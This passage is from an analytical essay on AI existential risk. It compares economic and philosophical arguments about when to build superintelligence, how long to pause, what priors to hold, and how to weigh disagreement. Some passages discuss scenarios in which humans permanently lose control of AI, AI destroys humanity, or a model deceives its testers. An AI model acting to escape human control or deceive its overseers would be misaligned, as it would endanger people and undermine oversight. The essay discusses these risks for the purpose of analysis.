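### Growth, danger and the price of safety

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones studies a related choice, in which AI makes people richer but may also kill them. He supposes that while AI runs, the economy and everyone's consumption grow by 10% a year, with a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society decides how many years to run it. Another year is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times what a person consumes in a year. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption.

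The ratio rises as people get richer, because another purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How fast it rises depends on γ (gamma), economists' measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption brings the same benefit, while at 2 or more, even infinite consumption would bring only a limited benefit.

| γ | Years of running AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
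|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the stopping point is a ratio of five. The United States has already passed that ratio, so society should never start. Jones admits he made up both risk figures. His more durable finding is that a small change in either the risk or γ changes the conclusion from embracing AI to refusing it.

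Jones's simple model leaves out background risk, so Ana and Ben would get the same answer from it. But Jones (2025) also considers AI that extends lives, and finds that even at γ = 3, people should accept a 25% risk of extinction if AI would halve their ordinary death rate. Both are risks of death, so they can be compared directly, without estimating the value of extra consumption. Reducing the chance of nuclear war would count in the same way, so background risk can justify gambles that higher incomes can't. Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds the option of pausing while safety improves, and in his corrected code, a pause is best under some assumptions.

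In the 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner assume that the present is already dangerous and that the annual risk of catastrophe depends on the technology people have. If civilisation must pass through a stage with a 0.1% risk each year, spending 50 years there brings a 4.9% chance of catastrophe, while spending 25 years brings a 2.5% chance. If it stays there forever, catastrophe is eventually certain. Moving through such stages faster reduces the total risk, provided that a safer stage lies beyond them.

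They agree with Thorstad that people have mostly asserted the time of perils without defending it, and they offer an economic reason to believe in it. A poor society accepts dangerous technology because it badly needs the income, but as it grows richer, it has more to lose and can more easily give up some consumption for safety. Risk therefore rises and then falls, as pollution has in many countries. Their example starts in 1949, with the economy growing by 2% a year. The hazard rate is about 0.1% now and peaks around the middle of this century, and humanity has about a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe for good. Jumping ten years ahead today would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

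The gain is larger for people who think the present is more dangerous. Skipping ten years would raise the chance of long-term survival, in relative terms, by about 2% at Ana's hazard rate and by 0.01% at Ben's.

This result gives only limited support for building AI quickly. It concerns progress in all technologies together, so it barely applies to speeding up AI while vaccines and disarmament stay where they are. It also depends on the danger coming from having a technology. If the danger comes from developing it, speed makes no difference when each invention carries a fixed one-off risk, and does harm when hurrying raises that risk. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter that welcomes the paper, argues that taking ten steps to safe AI in five years instead of twenty means less exposure to AI risk. That is true only if the danger lies in the time between the steps. A company that skips its safety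 tests to finish in five years makes the steps themselves more dangerous.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept most of these limits. Their main results also assume that governments respond sensibly to danger. They stress that their argument is not a case against regulating risky technology, since strict regulation is one of the benefits they expect from growth. In the abstract of a later version (2025), they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. This does not settle whether AI is now advancing more slowly than that rate.

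### Bostrom on when to build superintelligence

Nearly all people alive today will die of age or disease within a century, a much greater danger than any in Ana's estimate. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when they should want superintelligence if they care only about their own lives. He compares their situation to that of a patient with severe heart disease, who might die during an operation but will certainly die without one, rather than to Russian roulette.

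He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 more years on average. Let *p* be the risk that launching superintelligence causes extinction. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives a longer expected life if (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so people should accept any risk of extinction below 97%.

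People deciding whether to launch advanced AI can usually wait, so they don't have to choose between launching now and never launching. In Bostrom's basic model of waiting, one in 40 people die each year until the launch. If preparation removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year, the best time to launch in this model is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. That means waiting about nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and launching immediately if it starts at 10%.

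Ana's and Ben's views of the world hardly change the acceptable risk here. Adding Ana's background hazard to the death rate raises it from 19% to 20%, and adding Ben's leaves it at 19%. The death rate alone is more than ten times Ana's background hazard, so someone who reasons like this will be in a hurry even if civilisation is completely safe.

However, the model's death rate of 2.5% a year is too high for a short delay. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. He uses 2.5% because it matches an average of 40 remaining years, but deaths are concentrated in old age, and most people would survive a wait of five or ten years. With 0.8% in his formula, the acceptable risk falls to about 6%, or 8% with Ana's background hazard. Both are still far above the 2% and 0.01% that Ana and Ben would accept if they cared only about humanity's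 survival.

Bostrom finds that caring less about the distant future favours launching superintelligence later, unless life after the launch would be much better than life now. A breakthrough against ageing that didn't need superintelligence could justify waiting fifty years, since most people would live to see the result. He also expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the actual system to study, then slow down after the easiest gains. He therefore recommends what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth": moving quickly until superintelligence is possible, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely.

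*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves future generations out entirely. The version posted on a forum warns that an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk might never be written, and that an overall judgement would have to include other factors. The omission matters a great deal because if superintelligence goes wrong, the loss includes everyone who might have lived later, whereas a delay would lead to the deaths of only some of the people alive now.

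In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom thinks older people should generally want superintelligence sooner, since they have less time to wait. Haggstrom is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. They may disagree more about how large *p* is and how fast it would fall than about the value of a long life.

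### Who holds which view?

Beliefs about background risk and about AI combine in four ways. Few public figures give a number for background risk, so working out which combination each one holds takes some guesswork.

Toby Ord thinks the world is fragile and is cautious about AI. He estimates background risk at about 7% and AI risk at 10%. If AI risk falls by a tenth each year, the waiting model gives a delay of about 25 years with these estimates. Someone in his position fears the risks of waiting, but is more afraid of launching AI carelessly.

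Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, also expects civilisation to end, but he favours speed. In *Tyler Cowen*, a 2020 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he recalled estimating, "in semi-joking, but also semi-serious fashion", that humanity had another 700 or 800 years. He was worried about weapons of mass destruction. He thought a major war was unlikely in any one year but almost certain in the long run, and he asked what would happen once a nuclear weapon cost $50,000. If 750 years is the average time remaining, the risk is about 0.13% a year, or 12% a century. That is much closer to Ana's estimate than to Ben's, although Cowen meant the end of civilisation as we know it and didn't expect every human to die.

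Ana's reason for hurrying was that AI might end the danger. Cowen's reasoning in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview is closer to Thorstad's. He said that if civilisation could last almost forever, people would care only about safety and hardly at all about growth. If it has centuries left instead of millions of years, making life better in the meantime matters more. He has since argued for pressing ahead with AI, partly because nobody can foresee its effects. *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he runs with Alex Tabarrok, recommended Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper. But if AI doesn't change the risk of war, the waiting model gives no survival reason to hurry, and the case for speed has to rest on the benefits of growth and better medicine.

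Narayanan and Kapoor are the clearest example of people who think the world is robust and are fairly relaxed about AI, though they worry more about whether governments will do their part.

Someone can also think the world is robust and worry only about AI. The policies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose come close to this view. According to Bostrom, they want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms, with no end date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. During a fifty-year ban, the chance of catastrophe from other causes would be 11% by Ana's estimate and only 0.05% by Ben's, so someone who shares Ben's view of the world can support a ban more easily.

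But a person who is nearly certain that AI would kill everyone doesn't need to share Ben's view to favor waiting. If launching now carried a 95% risk, even Ana should prefer to wait fifty years if that brought the risk below about 94%. Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore think the world is quite fragile and still want their ban. Since people who fear AI also tend to give higher estimates for other dangers, fewer people may worry about AI alone than it seems.

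Some people are hard to place. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published arguments in 2026 that Haggstrom describes as accelerationist. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites him for the view that slowing down could buy a year or two for safety research. Both descriptions could be accurate, since someone may want AI soon and still want the last stage to go more slowly, as Bostrom does.

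### Pauses, release rules and resilience

The four combinations favour different policies, though the policies overlap more than the beliefs do:

| View | Pauses | Release rules | Spending on resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile and cautious | As long as safety improves quickly | Strict, but not perfect safety | High, because it also makes waiting safer |
| Fragile and in favour of speed | Short, and only just before launch | Accept several percent of risk if AI would reduce other dangers | High until AI can help |
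| Robust and relaxed | None | Ordinary rules for each use of AI | The main defence |
| Robust but worried about AI alone | Decades if necessary | Very strict, since waiting costs little | Mostly against AI itself |

Pauses of the length under discussion in 2026 add little background risk. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped advancing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also finds that a leader pausing alone could sustain the pause for about 12 months, though this result largely follows from the paper's assumptions about the rival. A one-year pause exposes Ana to a 0.22% chance of some other catastrophe. If *p* is 10%, she should accept the pause as long as it lowers *p* to 9.8% or less. Her fragile world view therefore gives her only a very weak reason to oppose a one-year pause,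 though it does give her a reason to oppose a fifty-year ban.

Ana has more to fear from a pause that goes wrong. Bostrom lists many ways this could happen. For example, a national security exemption could push AI into secret military projects, a pause that came too early could leave people unwilling to accept one later, and a temporary ban could become permanent. If a badly designed pause raised *p* by even half a percentage point, it would harm her more than twice as much as a year of background risk. Bostrom is more favourable to a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new enforcement powers and ends when a competitor catches up.

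Gan reports that the AI Futures Project has suggested limiting how much existential risk each company may create, for example to 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. A risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% a year, some fifty times Ana's background hazard. If five companies each ran at the limit for a year and their risks were independent, the total risk would be about 45%. Even someone who sees the world as very fragile should want a lower limit if companies could meet it without a long delay.

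It is uncertain whether they could. Gan models a period of rapid progress that would last 18 months at full speed and, by the AI Futures Project's figures, carry a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. In this scenario, the most advanced system would be about 57 times over the monthly limit. Even if a company devoted all its computing power to safety research, it would need at least 17 months to bring the danger down to the limit. It could then develop AI at the original pace while still using spare computing power for safety. This plan could reduce the total risk to 8%, even if safety research were only just productive enough for it to work. Customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

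All of this, including the waiting model, depends on how quickly safety research reduces danger, which Gan notes nobody has measured. If *p* is 75% and a month of research would cut it to 70%, humanity's chance of survival rises by a fifth, from 25% to 30%. A month of Ana's background risk lowers that chance by about 0.02%. Background risk becomes a serious reason to launch only when AI is already fairly safe or when safety research has almost stopped producing results.

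Nielsen, Narayanan and Kapoor all favour spending on resilience. Such spending would also let Ana wait longer for safer AI. If better vaccines, food reserves and nuclear safeguards halved her background hazard, she could wait about 21 years instead of 15, and her chance of survival would rise from 94.7% to 96.6%.

Reducing AI risk directly can also be worth a lot to people who care only about those alive today. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses what people pay to avoid ordinary dangers to estimate that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. Most of the cases he models justify at least 1% a year. Ben could accept this argument without changing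 his mind about how robust the world is, as long as he thought the AI risk was real and the money would reduce it.

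## Which starting assumption is reasonable when evidence is thin?

How long a pause should last and how much to spend on safety both depend on how dangerous AI is. Nobody has much direct evidence about that, so people's estimates depend heavily on their priors. A belief that the world is fragile or robust often serves as that prior, because it affects how dangerous a person expects any new thing to be.

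Starting assumptions matter more for some dangers than for others, as the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* (2022). Climate scientists can use models that have been tested, records of past temperature changes and precise concepts such as sea level. In 2022, people studying the danger from AI had to rely on rough analogies and abstract arguments with ambiguous words such as "intelligence". Researchers can now study far more capable systems, but experiments on them still can't settle what a system much more capable than people would do.

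Garfinkel noticed that some people start with a probability near 50% that AI will kill everyone, and want evidence before lowering it. They ask how the world would look different if AI were not going to do so. Others, including him, start with a low probability and want evidence before raising it. The concerned and sceptical groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration differed in much the same way.

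Suppose both kinds of people accept some evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. This means they would be three times as likely to see it if AI will cause an existential catastrophe as if it won't. Each multiplies their odds by three:

| Independent pieces of evidence | Started at 50% | Started at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.1% |
| One | 75% | 0.3% |
| Three | 96% | 2.6% |
| Seven | 99.95% | 69% |

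After three pieces of evidence, the gap between the two people's estimates has grown from 50 percentage points to 94, although neither has made a mistake. The person who started low needs seven pieces to get above even odds. Those pieces would have to be independent, but many arguments about AI share the same assumptions.

Garfinkel also explains why the dangers people fear most tend to be the ones they understand least. His example is two slot machines, each with a 10% chance of always paying and a 90% chance of never paying. One has a model number, so a gambler can call the manufacturer and will most likely learn that it never pays. If so, the gambler should prefer the other machine, which has no markings and still has a 10% chance of paying. In the same way, people may fear AI more than climate change largely because they have learned more about the climate. Garfinkel doesn't think this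 makes their fear irrational. He expects that understanding AI better would probably make people less worried, but it might make them much more worried.

### The case for starting low

The simplest argument for a low prior is that humanity has never gone extinct. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* concludes that any estimate of the danger from technology ought to start from zero. If the starting estimate were literally zero, though, no amount of evidence could raise it. Laplace's rule of succession is a traditional way to turn a clean record into a probability. After *n* cases without a disaster, it gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that the next case will be one. If there have been a hundred major inventions and none has killed everyone, the chance for the next is 1/102, or about 1%. Counting ten thousand inventions would reduce it to about 0.01%. The clean record therefore supports a low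 prior, but how low depends on what one counts.

Failed predictions of ruin are another reason to start with a low estimate of a risk, though they count mainly against very high estimates. In the 1960s and 1970s, many serious people feared that overpopulation would soon bring disaster. Garfinkel thinks someone hearing this at the time could reasonably have given a 10% chance that it was a major risk, and it turned out not to be. If five independent warnings each had a 50% chance of being right, all five would fail only 3% of the time, compared with 59% if each had a 10% chance. Someone who starts at 10% should therefore expect a run of false alarms.

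A commenter on *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* thought even 10% was too high for a first estimate. For about 99 in 100 ideas that sound like possible threats to humanity, he expected to settle on a risk of 1% or less. Even if the remaining one were certain doom, his starting estimate should be at most 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100%, or about 2%. Garfinkel replied that he meant only the handful of most plausible dangers. For something like the collapse of honeybee populations, he would start below 1%.

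Some sceptics apply the same reasoning to when superintelligence will arrive. A commenter on *The basic argument for AI safety* argued that it could come in any of a great many decades, so it is very unlikely to come in any particular one. That would be a sensible prior for someone who knew nothing about the decade in question, but it is much less useful for a decade when AI has already proved famous mathematical conjectures.

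The sceptics' deepest objection is to relying on abstract reasoning when there is little data to check it against. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* suggested that many machine learning researchers doubt such reasoning provides any evidence. In terms of the table, they think its likelihood ratio is close to 1. If clever people could make an equally persuasive case for disaster whether or not one was coming, hearing that case shouldn't change how likely anyone thinks disaster is.

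*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* draws a stricter conclusion, that action on AI should rest on results that can withstand wide scrutiny and replication. This standard is good for choosing between malaria treatments, and researchers can also meet it for parts of the AI question, such as whether a model deceives its testers. But nobody can replicate an extinction, so anyone who demands such evidence before accepting that AI could cause one would reject the warning whether or not it was true.

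### What should AI be compared with?

A base rate depends on a reference class, the set of past cases that a person treats as similar to the new one. Scott Alexander showed how much the choice of class matters in his 2023 blog post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. If AI belongs with major inventions, none of which has killed everyone, the base rate is about zero. But he could also say that a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, as when *Homo erectus* followed *Homo habilis*, and that the predecessor died out every time, which would make the base rate about 100%. People who argue about AI call trading such comparisons "reference class tennis".

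Laplace's rule makes these figures less extreme, at 1% for inventions and 93% for successor species. Someone who gives inventions a 90% chance of being the right comparison, and successor species a 10% chance, should then put the risk at about 10%. Even a little doubt about which comparison is right changes the estimate much more than a more careful count of inventions would.

Both comparisons are poor. Ploughs and printing presses can't act on their own, and some of the older species may have evolved into their successors rather than being destroyed by them. A better argument would have to explain which features of AI matter and why, so the disagreement is again about whether AI is a tool or an agent, the main division that Field found among experts.

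The other objection to starting low, made by the concerned forecasters, is that survival may also require many things to go right. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) examines an argument with only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. People survive only if one of these premises is false, which could happen in four ways. Technical obstacles could stop AI from becoming powerful enough, or people could ban it. If powerful AI arrives, it could have goals that leave humanity unharmed, or people could always manage to stop it from doing harm.

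If each of these has an 80% chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed, the chance of disaster is 0.8^4, or about 41%. To lower that to 0.1%, someone would have to give each about an 82% chance of succeeding, even after the earlier ones have failed. In a commentary on the paper, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh says one advantage of this approach is that it shifts the burden of proof onto people who are confident humanity will survive.

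However, the result is too high if the list leaves out ways to survive, such as rival AI systems keeping one another in check. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) also uses the paper to point out the limits of "linear" models of risk. The true risk could be higher, though, if, as Vredenburgh worries, AI gradually weakens many connected institutions until an ordinary shock brings them down, as happened to banks in the financial crisis. Technical limits on how powerful AI can become would not prevent such a collapse.

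The order of reasoning shouldn't affect the answer. If someone gets 0.1% from a list of everything needed for disaster and 41% from a list of everything needed for survival, at least one list contains a mistake, and finding it would be more useful than arguing about which list to start with.

### Cowen and Alexander on uncertainty

Alexander's post was a reply to Tyler Cowen, who argued in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (March 2023) that nobody can predict what AI will do. Cowen pointed out that no one foresaw the scientific revolution or the wars of religion when the printing press first appeared. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He also thought that people become too pessimistic the longer they argue about AI, because destruction is easy to describe, while it is hard to explain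 in advance how a changed world would function.

Alexander called this the "safe uncertainty fallacy", in which someone reasons that because they have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He imagined astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what the aliens wanted. They might be scientists, missionaries or traders, or the ship might be empty. Someone could list a hundred possibilities, with the aliens killing everyone in only one, but that wouldn't make the risk 1%. Some possibilities are far more likely than others, and the length of the list depends on how finely the person divides the peaceful ones.

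The deadly possibilities can be divided up too. If there are a hundred different ways AI could kill everyone, each with a 0.3% chance, then each is a distant possibility, but together they come to 30%. So Cowen's claim that each scenario is unlikely can be true even if the overall danger is not small.

Alexander's own rule has a similar problem. He wrote that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. But a person who knows nothing about whether AI will bring extinction, stagnation or great prosperity would then give each one 50%, which adds up to 150%. Ignorance alone gives us no way to divide the possibilities, so it can't justify a prior of 50% any more than a prior of 1%. Alexander doesn't rely on the rule for his own estimate, which was 33% at the time and came from thinking about AI in particular.

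Alexander was right that uncertainty is no reason for reassurance, but his argument also counts against treating it as proof of great danger. Cowen's best point is that if destruction is always easier to describe, persuasive stories about it would exist even in a safe world, so their likelihood ratio would be closer to 1 than it seems. This is a reason to update less on such stories, but it doesn't show which assumption to start from.

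Cowen's essay also gives an argument for going ahead with AI that doesn't depend on his agnosticism. He thought that decades of American dominance and slow technological change were ending anyway, so things couldn't stay as they were. He also thought AI might help with other existential risks, and he saw no prospect of an international agreement to wait. Although he trusted that AI would do more good than harm, this argument is closer to Ana's reason for hurrying than to anything Ben believes, because it starts from the danger of a world without AI.

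### When the analysis itself might be wrong

Someone who starts low may feel even safer after reading a careful calculation that puts a risk near zero. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this reassurance has a limit. A calculation gives the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The full chance also has to include the possibility that the argument is flawed:

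P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is seriously flawed. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million. The total chance of catastrophe is slightly higher, about a thousand times the report's figure.

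A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that if people scrutinised all biomedical journals as closely as the top ones, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers. The flaw can be a calculation error, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric. It can also be a model that leaves something out, like the one that led scientists to underestimate the yield of the Castle Bravo bomb. Or an entire theory can be missing, as when Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity was heating it.

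Ord and colleagues applied their argument to particle colliders. One safety analysis had concluded, in about 30 steps, that the risk of a collider in the United States producing strange matter that destroys the Earth was less than two in a billion a year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, there would be a 0.3% chance of at least one error, more than a million times the risk the analysis reported. Ord and colleagues also cited Tegmark and Bostrom, who found after the collider had run for five years that the safety argument was flawed because it ignored observation selection effects. If Thomas is right that survival counts as ordinary evidence, this was not really a flaw, but Ord and colleagues' general point doesn't depend on it.

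When CERN built a more powerful collider near Geneva, one physicist put the chance of a black hole disaster at less than 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No one can be that confident in an argument, but physicists can be much more confident in several independent arguments than in one. The collider's safety analysis used three, each meant to hold even if the others failed. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a billion.

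The hardest number to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it should be. It is roughly the estimate a person would have given before reading the analysis, so the result still depends on their prior. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, someone whose prior was 50% should put the resulting risk at one in 2,000, while someone whose prior was one in a million should put it at one in a billion. The possibility of error limits how much a calculation can reassure people, but it doesn't determine what they should believe when they have no calculation.

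Arguments that AI will almost certainly kill everyone can also be wrong. Suppose a pessimist estimates the risk at 99% based on one argument, and a sceptic estimates it at 0.1% based on another. Each thinks there is a 20% chance that their own argument is flawed, and without that argument each would put the risk at 5%. The pessimist's estimate should then fall to about 80%, and the sceptic's should rise to about 1.1%, eleven times the original figure. This correction makes sense for an estimate based on a single argument. The 0.12% that sceptical forecasters gave may already allow for their own mistakes, in which case it would be wrong to correct it again.

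### Burden of proof and precaution

People often try to settle the choice of prior by saying that the other side has the burden of proof. In *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) distinguish between making a decision and revising a belief. A court has to convict or acquit, so it needs a threshold for how much proof is enough. People discussing a question often just want to become more or less confident of the answer, which requires no threshold. "You haven't proved that AI is dangerous" may be a good reply to someone who wants to ban AI, but it is no reason to think that AI is unlikely to be dangerous.

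The right threshold for action depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price borrows an example from Heather Douglas. Hospitals treat many healthy people as possible heart attack patients because missing a real one is so harmful, while criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. In general, a precaution that would prevent a disaster is worth taking if the probability of the disaster exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss the disaster would cause.

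If an existential catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as a precaution's downsides, the precaution is worth taking when the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1%. After one piece of evidence, the two people in the table were at 75% and 0.3%, so both should take it. If the catastrophe would be only ten times as bad, the threshold would be 10%, and they would disagree. Their priors matter a great deal for decisions about a long ban, but very little for cheap safety tests.

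*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* quotes an old example from Eliezer Yudkowsky of how easily people confuse prediction with action. It is conservative to assume that half as many drivers as expected will pay when planning a toll bridge, but ten times as many, most of them in heavy trucks, when deciding how strong to make it. A person can likewise make modest predictions about AI and still want safeguards designed for a system far more powerful than they expect.

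Price suggests that AI should be safer than commercial flying, which has about one serious accident per ten million flights. By comparison, before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers thought the real risk was about one in 100. Price doesn't think his standard commits him to fearing every imaginable disaster, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

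However, it may be impossible to show that AI meets Price's standard. Under Ord and colleagues' formula, even a safety case that looks perfect but has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed would pass only if the risk from AI, were the case flawed, was below 0.01%. Someone who starts by assuming a 0.1% risk could never accept such a case, and would have to reject AI permanently unless the standard also counted its benefits.

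The precautionary principle, which calls for action against serious harm before the evidence is conclusive, has a strong and a weak form in law. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies both to AI. The strong form requires developers to show that their products are safe, partly because developers have most of the information about those products. The weak form merely allows governments to impose restrictions while the danger is uncertain.

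Neither form of the precautionary principle specifies whether to judge decisions one at a time or together. As Vredenburgh points out, each release of a slightly better AI system may add too little risk to justify precaution, even if all the releases together add a great deal. A hundred releases with a 0.1% risk each would carry a combined risk of about 9.5%. The principle could therefore permit every release if each is judged separately, but forbid the series if the releases are judged together.

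### Can either side shift the burden?

In a 2023 podcast with Russ Roberts, Cowen argued that people who expect AI to destroy humanity need to make a more convincing case, and that they are too willing to give the state more power over an uncertain risk. By contrast, *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that we should take the danger seriously now, because superintelligence might arrive within five years and we can't be confident humanity would long survive it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises Alex Flint's 2021 essay on AI risk as likewise ending with the premise that prudence demands precaution.

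An argument from a default assumption begs the question if the default includes what the other side denies. People who presume that AI is safe until someone shows otherwise are already treating it as another invention, and it is already a successor species to those who presume that anything more intelligent than people will defeat them.

It is better to argue from how much harm a mistake would do, because that doesn't require agreement on how likely an AI catastrophe is. But precaution doesn't always favour delay. If Ana is right about background risk and AI would reduce it, a long delay could also end in an existential catastrophe, and she could demand that supporters of a ban prove that waiting is safe. Ben thinks we would lose very little by waiting, so precaution favours delay much more clearly on his view. Whether precaution favours delay can therefore depend on how fragile the world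 is, which is the question the appeal to precaution was meant to avoid.

Developers' access to information is a fairer reason to place some of the burden on them. A company can test its own system far more easily than outsiders can, whether the system is dangerous or harmless. Even a sceptic with a very low prior can accept that the company should run the tests and publish the results. This is a much weaker requirement than proving that its AI could never cause a catastrophe, which no company could do.

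## How can people check their own sense of how fragile the world is?

Ana might have ended up with Ben's view of the world with a calmer temperament or different friends, and Ben might have ended up with hers if he had been more anxious. But temperament and friends don't affect how often pandemics happen or whether a collapse would be permanent. Philosophers use the term "debunking argument" for the reasoning that a belief deserves less trust because its causes would have produced it whether or not it was true.

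### When should its origin weaken a belief?

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, even though both groups knew the same arguments. It disturbed him that he might hold his view only because of where he had studied.

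In *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), Katia Vavova uses Cohen's case to ask when the origin of a belief should make a person less sure of it. Every belief has some causes unrelated to its truth, so if such a cause were enough to discredit a belief, almost all beliefs would be discredited. She argues that people should lose confidence to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, meaning a reason that doesn't rest on the belief in question or on the arguments for it.

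She imagines a volunteer in an experiment who reads some data on whether pets help chronically ill patients and finds the data overwhelming. The researchers then tell the volunteer that half the participants had first watched a video with hidden cues that made them read the data that way. The volunteer can't reply that she must have been in the other half because the data really are overwhelming, since that is the judgement in doubt. She has to set that judgement aside, which leaves a 50% chance that the cues caused it.

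Ana has received no such email, but she knows that anxious people are less likely to see the world as safe, and that people's general outlook hardly reflects the dangers they have met. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that her temperament produced her 20% estimate of background risk, and that she would otherwise say 1%. Her estimate should then fall by about half, to 10.5%. Ben has reason to doubt his 0.1% too, because a calm temperament is no better a guide to the risk of nuclear war than a nervous one. If he also puts the chance at 50% and would otherwise say 1%, his estimate should rise more than fivefold, to 0.55%.

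Vavova rejects a stricter rule, under which people must lose confidence in a belief unless they can show independently that they are reliable. Nobody can show that about predictions of human extinction, so Ana and Ben would both have to give up their views, and most other people would have to give up many more beliefs. Vavova also considers a belief so basic that everything else a person thinks rests on it, which leaves nothing to test it against. For some people, the sense that the world is fragile may be almost that basic. Ana, however, can test hers against the survival formula and the record of past wars, which don't depend on how she feels.

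The philosopher Roger White argued that these worries are really about disagreement, and that Cohen was troubled because equally able people at Harvard disagreed with him. Vavova replies that if a dictator had brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, but the belief would still be suspect. Ana has both problems, since her temperament may have influenced her belief, and Ben, who seems just as sensible, disagrees with her.

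### Splitting the bill

In a talk at Swarthmore College, David Christensen imagined that he and a friend with an equally good record at mental arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill and get different answers. He said that he should look for the explanation of the disagreement without relying on his own calculation, and move towards his friend's answer if his own mistake is as good an explanation as hers (Swarthmore Phoenix, *Philosopher Urges Epistemological Conciliation*, 2007). Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006) defends the "equal weight view". On this view, if you thought beforehand that you and a friend were equally likely to be right if you disagreed, you should still think so when you do.

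Elga supports this with an example about horse races. You and a friend watch a series of races and sometimes disagree about which horse won. Suppose you were entitled to be 70% confident in your own judgement each time you disagreed. After many disagreements, you would be almost certain that you had the better record without learning any of the results, which is absurd. Ana risks this mistake if she counts each of Ben's low estimates, for nuclear war, disease and so on, as another error and concludes from the total that he is complacent.

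Some philosophers think instead that whoever judged the evidence correctly can keep their view. This may be true, but it doesn't help Ana decide whether to keep hers, because she and Ben each think they judged the evidence correctly.

Elga points out that people can give two opinions equal weight without averaging them. In Ana and Ben's case, it isn't clear what the average would be. Halfway between 20% and 0.1% is about 10%, but the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.6%. On Elga's view, Ana should consider how likely she would have thought each of them was to be right before she worked through the question, given the circumstances of their disagreement. If you calculate your share of a modest dinner as $28 and your friend gets $280, you can reasonably suspect that she made the mistake. Ana may find Ben's 0.1% just as absurd, but he finds her 20% absurd too. If neither has a better record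 in such disagreements, they are again equally likely to be right.

Friends who disagree about a bill can check it with a calculator, and over the years they learn how often each of them is right. Ana and Ben have no such record for predictions about the end of civilisation, so they have to look for other signs of who is likely to be mistaken.

### Who ends up in which job?

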